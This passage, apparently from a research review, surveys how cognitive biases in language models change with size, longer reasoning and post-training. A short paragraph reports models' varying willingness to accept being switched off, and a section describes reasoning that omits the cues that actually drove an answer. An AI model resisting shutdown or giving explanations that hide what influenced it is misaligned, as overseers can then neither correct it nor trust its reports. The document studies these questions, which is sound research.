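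When larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones, researchers call it inverse scaling. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for examples, and eleven tasks won. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the tasks on a model larger than any in the contest. On six of them, performance fell and then recovered as models grew, and on only four did it still get steadily worse with size. Intuitive errors had also been increasing up to GPT-3 in 2022, but that trend ended within a year.

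The rate of intuitive errors fell from 80% in davinci-003 to 15% in the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Greater size probably did not cause the drop. OpenAI says it made this version by training davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two models are likely to be about the same size. ChatGPT also tended to write out its reasoning, but this explains little of the improvement, because the GPT-3.5 version did about as well when the researchers told it not to.

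Another possibility is that ChatGPT had seen many similar puzzles in training. When Hagendorff and colleagues showed davinci-003 two solved examples of one type of puzzle, its accuracy on that type rose from 2% to 92%. On the bat-and-ball type, it took 30 examples to raise accuracy from 0% to 78%. If a few examples can raise accuracy this much, ChatGPT's improvement need not reflect better general judgement.

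The researchers also used 50 "semantic illusions", questions that contain a false assumption. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often say two, though the Ark was Noah's. Davinci-003 spotted the false assumption 18% of the time, while ChatGPT spotted it 74% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. The questions are too varied for a model to learn one trick that solves them all, so some of the improvement was probably general.

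### Beliefs and preferences in four model families

All of those questions have correct answers. Bini and colleagues also asked about preferences, and analysed those questions separately. They tested three models from each of four developers, all released between 2022 and 2024: a large, advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered sixteen classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each.

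One preference question in the test puts two scenarios in the same prompt. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and can either take another $500 or accept a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and can either lose $500 or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every one of their 100 responses, so they treated identical prospects differently within a single response. Llama 3 70B always chose the safe option in both scenarios.

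The next table covers all six preference questions for the large models. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of human-like answers, then the percentage that Bini and colleagues counted as rational under expected utility theory. Any remaining answers were neither.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains and gambling with losses | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
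| Loss aversion | 0 / 100 | 66 / 34 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 100 |
| Misjudging the weight of probabilities | 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 |
| Judging a choice in isolation (narrow framing) | 81 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Avoiding gambles with unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Being most impatient about delays that start now (hyperbolic discounting) | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 7 |

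Most answers were human-like in 15 of the 24 cells. The models' results matched completely only for ambiguity aversion. This bias is one of the easier ones to defend, since a cautious person may have good reason to avoid a gamble with undisclosed odds.

The same models did much better on belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. None of the four ever committed the conjunction fallacy or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. But Llama 3 70B showed anchoring in every response, and Claude 3 Opus did in 57% of its responses. Claude also got the base-rate question wrong every time, though only 10% of its answers were the typical human error. GPT-4 always made the human mistake on one of the three questions about sample size, but never on the other two.

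Compared with older models, the advanced ones were 23 percentage points less likely to answer a preference question rationally and 27 points more likely to answer it as people do. On belief questions, however, they were 41 points more likely to be right and 33 points less likely to make the human error. Larger models were likewise 33 points less likely than smaller ones to answer preference questions rationally and 24 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. They were also 22 points more likely to answer preference questions as people do, but that difference was not statistically significant.

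Google's models show the improvement in beliefs most clearly. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Anthropic's models show the change in preferences. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

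Bini and colleagues tested the six newer models that could read charts for the same split in two tasks closer to finance. In the first, each model saw 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. In such a series, a fixed share of any departure from the average carries over to the next period. If that share is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 above average, the best forecast is 10 above average. People forecast as if the share were larger than it is, and so did the three smaller models. The larger models' forecasts were close to correct for the next period, but they made the same error as people when forecasting five periods ahead. The larger models also did worse on short forecasts after the researchers told them what kind of process produced the series, which does not happen with people.

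The second task gives weaker support for the trend in preferences. Each model was given a chart of a stock's price and decided how much to invest. People tend to invest more when the most eye-catching movements are gains. Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models are more human-like here, because eye-catching gains raised their investments relative to those of smaller models. But such gains went with lower investment in the smaller GPT and Gemini models, and the effect was still negative, though less so, in the larger ones. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more, as people do. On another measure, GPT-4 was less human-like than its smaller counterpart, because its investments depended much less on how attractive a stock would look under prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

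Averaging results on belief and preference questions would hide a difference that matters for extrapolating to future systems. Progress on questions with correct answers does not show that preferences will become less biased too. A future system could answer every belief question correctly and still choose differently when a gain is reworded as a loss. It would score perfectly on tests of reasoning, but its advice would still depend on how someone phrased the options.

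Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer models might learn human preferences because developers train them more heavily on human feedback, and that more data and computation might help them learn the statistical facts behind the belief questions. They did not test either idea directly.

The comparison also depends on only six preference questions and four pairs of models. Repeating a question adds little information when a model gives the same answer all 100 times. One of the pairs is odd because it treats GPT-4o as the "smaller" version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o's size is unpublished and it scores slightly higher on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

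### Coherence across many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They took 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which event they would prefer in each of many pairs.

One measure was how often a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

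The researchers also tested whether a single scale of value could account for each model's choices. In their model, the value of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Their valuations of gambles also came closer to what expected utility theory requires.

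This is compatible with the human-like answers that Bini and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Someone whose choice changes when a question mentions deaths instead of lives saved can still rank the options without cycles under each wording. Mazeika and colleagues did vary what they call framing, but they only rephrased the request and did not redescribe gains as losses. For example, they changed "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"

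They also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Combining the two orders makes this bias look like indifference. That is reasonable for finding the underlying preference, but a user who asks only once gets the biased answer.

One result in the same study agrees with the trend towards human preferences. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better and an exponential one worse. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces the value of money by the same proportion, so the passage of time alone never reverses a choice. Under hyperbolic discounting, which is closer to what people do,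 a sum A after n months is worth

V = A / (1 + kn).

With k = 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth $982 today, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by two years, the $1,080 is worth about $309 today and the $1,000 about $294, so the model chooses to wait for the $1,080. Once the two years have passed, it would choose the $1,000 instead.

Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend describes only models that had one. The trend still complicates the argument that capable agents will shed inconsistent preferences because such preferences leave them worse off. A model's choices can become more orderly and settle into a pattern that includes a human bias.

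### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Combining repeated answers, as that study did, hides how much they differ. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the differences themselves. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, the error in the model's average answer, whether or not a person would make the same mistake. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the paper's term for the share of the total error that comes from variance.

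Variance can make up a larger share of the error even as models improve. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.50, of which 0.30 is bias² and 0.20 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is bias² and 0.12 is variance. The larger model has less of both, but variance makes up 60% of its error, compared with 40% for the small model.

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped knowledge questions by difficulty, judged by how long the largest model reasoned about them, and collected at least 30 answers per question. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance made up a constant or growing share of the error as size increased, though the trend was noisy. The researchers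 also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, and in these too, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

This is mildly encouraging for systematic errors of belief, because they count as bias, the part of the error that shrank. The result doesn't apply to inconsistent preferences, because the method requires a correct answer to compare with. The study also didn't deliberately vary irrelevant features, as tests of cognitive bias do. An anchor would add to the variance if it appeared in only some samples, and to the bias if the same anchor appeared in all of them.

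When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging ten answers to the same question can therefore reduce a model's erratic mistakes, but it will not remove an error that the model makes every time.

### What else changes between generations

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in more than size. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 2 trillion for Llama 2. Developers have also changed their network designs and post-training methods, so comparing generations cannot show which change affected a bias.

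Comparing models within a generation isolates the effect of size better, but sometimes only slightly. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the smaller model may have inherited tendencies from the larger one. Bini and colleagues point out that the two Llama 3 models have similar designs and training data and differ mainly in size. That makes them the best pair for isolating its effect, but a single pair is weak evidence for a general rule.

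Exposure to the tests is harder to rule out. The sixteen questions come from well-known experiments, and newer models' training data contains more text about them. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to belief questions and report what most people chose on preference questions. Learning this material alone would make a model's answers more accurate on belief questions and more human-like on preference questions, which is the pattern Bini and colleagues found.

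One of their own experiments makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three related questions, the models then gave human-like answers about 20 percentage points more often than when they were told only to act as a rational investor. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but the models may also have imitated the behaviour that the summary described.

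The forecasting results are harder to explain by memorisation, because the researchers generated the series at random and no model had seen them before. The evidence that beliefs improve therefore does not come only from the famous questions. The investment task was the corresponding check on preferences, and its results were mixed, so the trend towards correct beliefs is better established than the trend in preferences.

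### Evidence from newer models

In most other studies, too, larger or newer models make fewer errors of belief. Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found less anchoring in the larger ones. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that larger models gave probabilities that contradicted one another less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites both studies. Anchoring is the least settled case because Lou and Sun found a contrary result for GPT models.

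*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the famous Wason card task, which Chinchilla often failed, the models did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. They still made errors on questions about how common certain words are, a classic test of availability bias, and these errors varied with the language. A test in English alone can therefore make a bias seem to have disappeared when it remains in another language.

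Some recent results on preferences run against the trend towards human answers. In Kraishan's seven models, all released in 2025 or later, loss aversion and framing effects ran opposite to the human direction. Kraishan contrasts this reversal with earlier work, including that of Knipper and colleagues, who found reasoning models more resistant to framing, and notes that the seven models came from later generations of post-training than those studies examined. Kraishan takes the reversal's appearance in all seven models as evidence that it did not result from chance in the choice of questions. But all seven answered the same five questions per bias, so a peculiarity in those questions could have pushed every model the same way.

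*DeFrame* (2026) reports that the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded questions is generally smaller in larger models, though not in every setting. Its questions concern the fair treatment of social groups, so the result may not apply to choices between gambles.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 are about two years newer than the newest that Bini and colleagues tested. Testing these newer models on the $1,000 and $2,000 scenarios, with new amounts and a new story, would take little work and would show whether the human pattern has lasted, reversed or disappeared. Giving old and new models a larger set of matched questions would also show whether the disagreement with Kraishan comes from the models or from the tests.

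## Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Most of the newest models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes in thousands of words, before they answer. Dual-process theory in psychology is a well-known reason to expect this to reduce bias. It divides thinking into a fast, associative kind and a slow, deliberate kind, which Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2. On this account, the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle comes from System 1, and people who stop to check the sum can override it.

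*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) also likens the rapid pattern recognition of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, to System 1 and its step-by-step reasoning to System 2. If the comparison holds, a model's biases should shrink as it reasons for longer. An earlier result gives some reason to doubt this, since ChatGPT avoided intuitive errors about as well when Hagendorff and colleagues told it not to write out its reasoning. But that version of ChatGPT was not a reasoning model.

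### Six biases at different lengths of reasoning

Kraishan tested the prediction directly on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, using five scenarios for each of six biases and 12,350 queries in all. Kraishan compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with related models that don't.

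Kraishan also limited the reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but the limits had less effect than intended. Claude's average rose only from 437 tokens at the lowest limit to 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and the other two models often did not follow the limit, averaging between 1,300 and 1,600. The analysis therefore used the number of tokens each model actually produced.

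The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. Their average susceptibility was 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157, 95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). A large benefit from reasoning is also unlikely on these questions, because the models without reasoning scored about 0.25 and even the most favourable end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010.

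Bias did not reliably fall with the number of reasoning tokens either. Claude is the cleanest test because its reasoning ranged from none to about 800 tokens. Its susceptibility barely changed. GPT-5.1 became slightly more susceptible, but it used so few tokens that this is a comparison between some reasoning and none.

The signed scores, averaged over all the models and limits, differed greatly between biases:

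| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | p, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

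Only the first two results, for anchoring and framing, are reliable.

Anchoring did seem to weaken slightly when Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. The average anchoring score fell on all five items, by an average of 0.015. That is less than a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Longer reasoning did not lower the score by even that much.

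The study has few items for each bias and covers only short reasoning. GPT-5.1's 117 tokens are roughly 90 words. None of the seven models is among the strongest of autumn 2026, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. The results therefore don't rule out that stronger models would benefit from reasoning for tens of thousands of tokens. But they are evidence against the idea that a little deliberation is enough to correct these biases, as it often is when a person rechecks the bat-and-ball sum.

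### When a reversed score may not be an error

The largest score in the table may not reflect a mistake. Kraishan points out that a risk-neutral agent, which always picks the option with the highest average payoff, would also score strongly in the opposite direction from humans on the loss-aversion items.

Suppose you are offered a coin toss that wins you $150 or loses you $100. Many people refuse out of loss aversion. A risk-neutral agent accepts because the toss is worth $25 on average. A test that treats refusal as the human bias will count the agent's choice as a deviation in the opposite direction, even though the agent only calculated the average payoff.

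This explanation creates a problem for the score, which depends on the two versions of a scenario differing only in an irrelevant feature. A risk-neutral agent responds only to payoffs and probabilities, so if its answer would change between the versions, the payoffs or probabilities must have changed, and the shift is not evidence of bias.

The loss-aversion items also account for about a third of the models' average susceptibility, because their scores are so far from zero. If reasoning made a model calculate average payoffs more often, its susceptibility on these items could rise and hide an improvement on the others. Kraishan checked each bias separately and found no reliable change with the number of tokens, but a test with five items could easily miss a modest change.

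Framing effects are harder to justify. A risk-neutral agent would give the same answer to two descriptions of the same outcomes, so it would score zero. If the two versions are equivalent, a model that scores −0.336 is inconsistent, though in the opposite direction from humans.

### Choices between gambles

Reasoning models look much better on choices between gambles with stated odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave such choices to 20 models and 360 people. They started with three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, how they presented the odds, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

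The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent. For conversational models from the same developers, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles where people tend not to choose the option with the highest average payoff. Changing the order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected most of the conversational ones.

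This study and Kraishan's probably reached such different conclusions because they asked different kinds of questions. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both studies included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. In this study, if one option is a 70% chance of $100, a model can calculate its expected value, $70, and compare that with the other option. The managerial decisions in Kraishan's study couldn't be calculated this way. For loss aversion, the two studies may even have observed the same behaviour and scored it differently, because Ge and colleagues count closeness to a risk-neutral agent as rational, whereas Kraishan counts it as a reversed bias.

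Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are steady under gain and loss framing, but they did not test the kind of framing in the disease problem. Their measure of consistency is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is how often the model picks a given option in each version. This equals 1 only if the model's preference flips between gains and losses. That makes sense if the loss version turns every gain into an equal loss. An agent that prefers a sure $80 to a 70% chance of $100 should, if it is risk neutral, prefer a 70% chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $80.

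However, people who avoid risk with gains but take risks with losses also flip, so the measure counts this familiar human pattern as consistent. That may be why people scored better than conversational models on framing, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. Knipper and colleagues provide a better comparison with Kraishan. They found that two reasoning models were more resistant to framing but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

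The advantage of reasoning models also depended on how the odds were presented. In half of the study's comparison, models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, so they had to estimate the odds themselves. With these lists, the strongest reasoning models moved modestly away from risk-neutral choices, while most open models, including ones trained to reason, moved much further. An agent that learns about risks from experience would face something closer to the list than to the stated odds.

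The study also does not show that longer reasoning caused the improvement, because Ge and colleagues compared models with different training and did not vary how long a given model reasoned. Their pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematics was the main difference. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to risk-neutral choices, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the gain.

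### Medical questions with a misleading sentence

Medical questions are a useful test because many have correct answers but cannot be settled by a short calculation. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) introduced the BiasMedQA benchmark, which adds one misleading sentence to each question taken from the exam that physicians sit. To test recency bias, for example, the sentence describes a recent patient with similar symptoms and gives a diagnosis that is a wrong answer to the question. Another sentence says that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. The original instructions required a single-letter reply, which left models no room to reason in writing.

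*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compares two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, with their reasoning versions. On 1,273 cases, the reasoning versions were much more accurate overall, with odds of a correct answer 4.0 times as high for Llama and 3.6 times as high for Qwen. For example, quadrupling the odds would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%.

Yet reasoning did not consistently protect either model from the misleading sentences. In Llama, it increased vulnerability to recency bias, with an odds ratio of 0.5, and to frequency bias, where the sentence says that doctors most often make the wrong diagnosis, with a ratio of 0.6. If these ratios multiply the general advantage of reasoning, as they normally would in this kind of analysis, Llama's odds of answering correctly were still about twice as high with reasoning when the recency sentence was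 present. A doctor who wants the most accurate answer would then do better with the reasoning version, although the misleading sentence would lower its odds more.

Other medical questions have no single right answer, so a low bias score on them can be misleading. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested earlier models on clinical vignettes covering ten biases and found that the models' recommendations differed greatly from clinicians'. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compares answers from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google reasoning models on ten scenarios with answers from 2,507 physicians. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but it also kept giving the same answer where one might expect some variation.

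A model can avoid a bias by being rigid. If it always recommends surgery, changing the wording can't change its recommendation, so it will appear unbiased however poor its judgement is. The study measured rigidity with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and one bit when answers divide equally between two options. A group of physicians who split 60 to 40 would score 0.97 bits. The model's score of zero is not a sign of better judgement, especially since its answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. Four errors still persisted across the models, including hindsight bias, which is judging a past decision by how it turned out.

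Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, found different blind spots in models such as o1. They altered well-known puzzles and ethical dilemmas so that the usual answer no longer fitted. Mount Sinai, the New York medical institution behind the work, reports that models may still give the familiar answer and overlook the changed detail. The researchers suggest patterns in the training data as a cause.

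### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also introduce errors that a quick answer would have avoided. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple questions such as "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?" Between the description and the question, they inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. All the models tested answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant computer code in place of the probabilities, it fell to about 80%.

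The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked the model for more or less reasoning, and they also collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second method showed the largest drop, with DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falling from 70% to 30% when there were five distracting statements. But this doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. DeepSeek-R1 did not show the same drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning under both methods, which is better evidence that length causes errors.

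Like anchoring, these errors let irrelevant information affect the answer. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models noticed the distracting details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. The models seemed to try to use everything in the question, which works in an exam where every number matters but leads to errors when some of the figures are irrelevant.

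Models also made mistakes when a question's wording was familiar. The birthday paradox is that a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. Gema and colleagues described a room of people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, most of all for OpenAI's o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. Soffer and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake, answering a familiar problem instead of the one asked. In Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, it became more common when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning.

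In a third task, closer to ordinary judgement, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it reasoned briefly, but as it reasoned longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely corrected this. Without such examples, results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning.

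Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, so the results don't measure how often longer reasoning does harm in normal use. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests as reasoning grew longer. It also declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had once done worse than smaller ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have trained newer ones to stop sooner on easy questions.

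The length of reasoning can also affect stated preferences. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Neither accepting nor refusing is an error by the norms used here, but anyone measuring a model's preferences would have to specify how long the model reasons before answering.

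### Probable answers remain easier

Some biases come from the way language models work and have no obvious counterpart among the biases psychologists have documented in people. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of o1 for one of these using shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding is mechanical, so an odd string of words should be as easy to decode as a likely sentence.

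The early o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when it was highly improbable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the corresponding figures for GPT-4 as 51% and 13%. Reasoning therefore made the model far more accurate on both kinds of message but did not narrow the gap between them, which was 38 percentage points for GPT-4 and 45 for o1. The early o1 was also more accurate on probable answers when it swapped words, reversed lists and decoded Pig Latin, and it used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

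Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. If a model is not quite sure what the coded letters spell, it can combine that evidence with how likely each answer is as a piece of text:

odds of right to wrong answer = strength of evidence × prior odds.

Suppose the letters favour the right answer by 10 to 1, but a more familiar wrong answer is 20 times as probable as text. The odds for the right answer are then 10 × 1/20, or 1 to 2, so the model is more likely to give the wrong one. If careful reasoning strengthens the evidence to 1,000 to 1, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of the right answer. The preference for familiar text is as strong as before, but it now rarely changes the result.

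A bias like this could seem to disappear on easy questions but show up on hard ones. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared o1's performance on common and rare tasks. It sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but did substantially better with alphabetical order when the task was made harder by having every word begin with "i". On ciphers, it handled a shift of 12 as well as the much more common shift of 13 when the message was probable text, but worse when the message was improbable. A more capable system might therefore need harder tests to reveal a remaining bias.

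Later cipher tests give only indirect evidence on whether the gap that McCoy and colleagues found has closed in newer reasoning models, and they don't settle the question. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models handled real English words better than nonsense. GPT-4o's accuracy was the same at every tested letter position only for English text with a shift of three, the shift associated with Julius Caesar, so it may have memorised how common words look in that cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) includes several reasoning models and finds that better instructions help most with uncommon shifts.

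### Reasoning that justifies an answer without producing it

The comparison with human deliberation assumes that a model's written reasoning produces its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and, if the model's answer changes to match the hint, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Kraishan cites two studies of this kind. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models can give plausible explanations that leave out the cues that drove their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same in reasoning models, which usually did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

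The usual training does not prevent a model's stated reasoning from omitting what influenced its answer. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate human writing, which includes many arguments for conclusions the writer had already reached. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards checks the final answer, so a model can receive the full reward even if its stated steps had nothing to do with the result. The model can also draw on the whole question as it writes each word, so an irrelevant number in the question can influence the reasoning from the first sentence without appearing in it.

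In the anchoring test about the marketing manager, a model given no anchor might discuss competitors, demand and the risk of overspending, and recommend 40% of the budget. After a question that mentions 87%, it might discuss the same three things, put a little more weight on demand, and recommend 60%. Each answer would look well reasoned by itself, and only comparing the two would show that the number had an effect. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check it for bias.

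A model's answer does sometimes depend on the steps it writes. A model that works through a long sum or a cipher usually needs the intermediate results, and a mistake in one of them will carry through to the end. This may be why reasoning helps so much with mathematics and so little with Kraishan's scenarios, where a model can choose an option at once and find reasons for it afterwards. But steps that the answer depends on can still be biased. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's bias towards probable text could enter while it writes its reasoning, or when it chooses between several lines of reasoning and favours the one with the most plausible answer.

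In dual-process theory, deliberation corrects a bias by overriding the first answer that comes to mind. Models seem to do this rarely. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts cases in which a model signals a change of mind and then materially changes its approach. DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 5% of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems and under 2% of its attempts at a set of word puzzles. Accuracy was usually lower in attempts with such a change, though the change may not have caused this, since a model is more likely to change its approach on a problem it finds difficult. If a model seldom abandons its first approach, longer reasoning will mostly extend that approach, including any bias it began with.

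## Which stage of training the biases come from

The most direct way to find out where a bias came from is to change one stage of training, keep the rest the same and measure the bias again. Such experiments implicate both pretraining and post-training. Light tuning mostly preserves the tendencies a model acquires in pretraining, while full post-training can introduce a bias or reverse its direction.

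### Base models and their tuned versions

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early study, suggested that the biases came from instruction tuning. It compared three base models (the original GPT-3 davinci, Google's T5 and Mistral 7B) with tuned versions of each. The two tuned versions of GPT-3 were davinci-002, which had instruction tuning, and davinci-003, which added training on human feedback.

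They measured belief bias and two biases in choice, the certainty effect and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is the special value people put on a sure thing, as in the choice between a certain $30 and a gamble on $45. To see the decoy effect, suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone at $400 with a rating of 55 is worse than the second in both respects, so nobody should want it, but adding it makes people more likely to choose the second.

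The certainty effect score is how much more often a model chose an option once its outcome became certain. The belief bias score is how much more often the model judged arguments correctly when believability pointed to the right answer than when the arguments were about made-up objects.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
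| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The base models scored close to zero, and the tuned ones scored much higher. Results for the decoy effect were mixed, partly because some models ignored the content of the options. Base davinci, for instance, chose the last option almost every time.

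A low bias score can also mean that a model does not understand the task, as with the smallest models Hagendorff and colleagues tested. In the GPT-3 series, belief bias rose along with accuracy on the logic questions. GPT-4, however, had 84% accuracy and less belief bias than either davinci-002 or davinci-003.

The researchers also scored the base and tuned models differently. They read the tuned models' answers from the generated text, but base models tend not to answer questions directly, so for those they compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. They also showed the base models a few unrelated examples of the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. The GPT-3 and T5 base models still showed little bias, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. At least in Mistral, then,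 the bias was present before instruction tuning but showed clearly only when the prompt included examples.

### Swapping the instruction data

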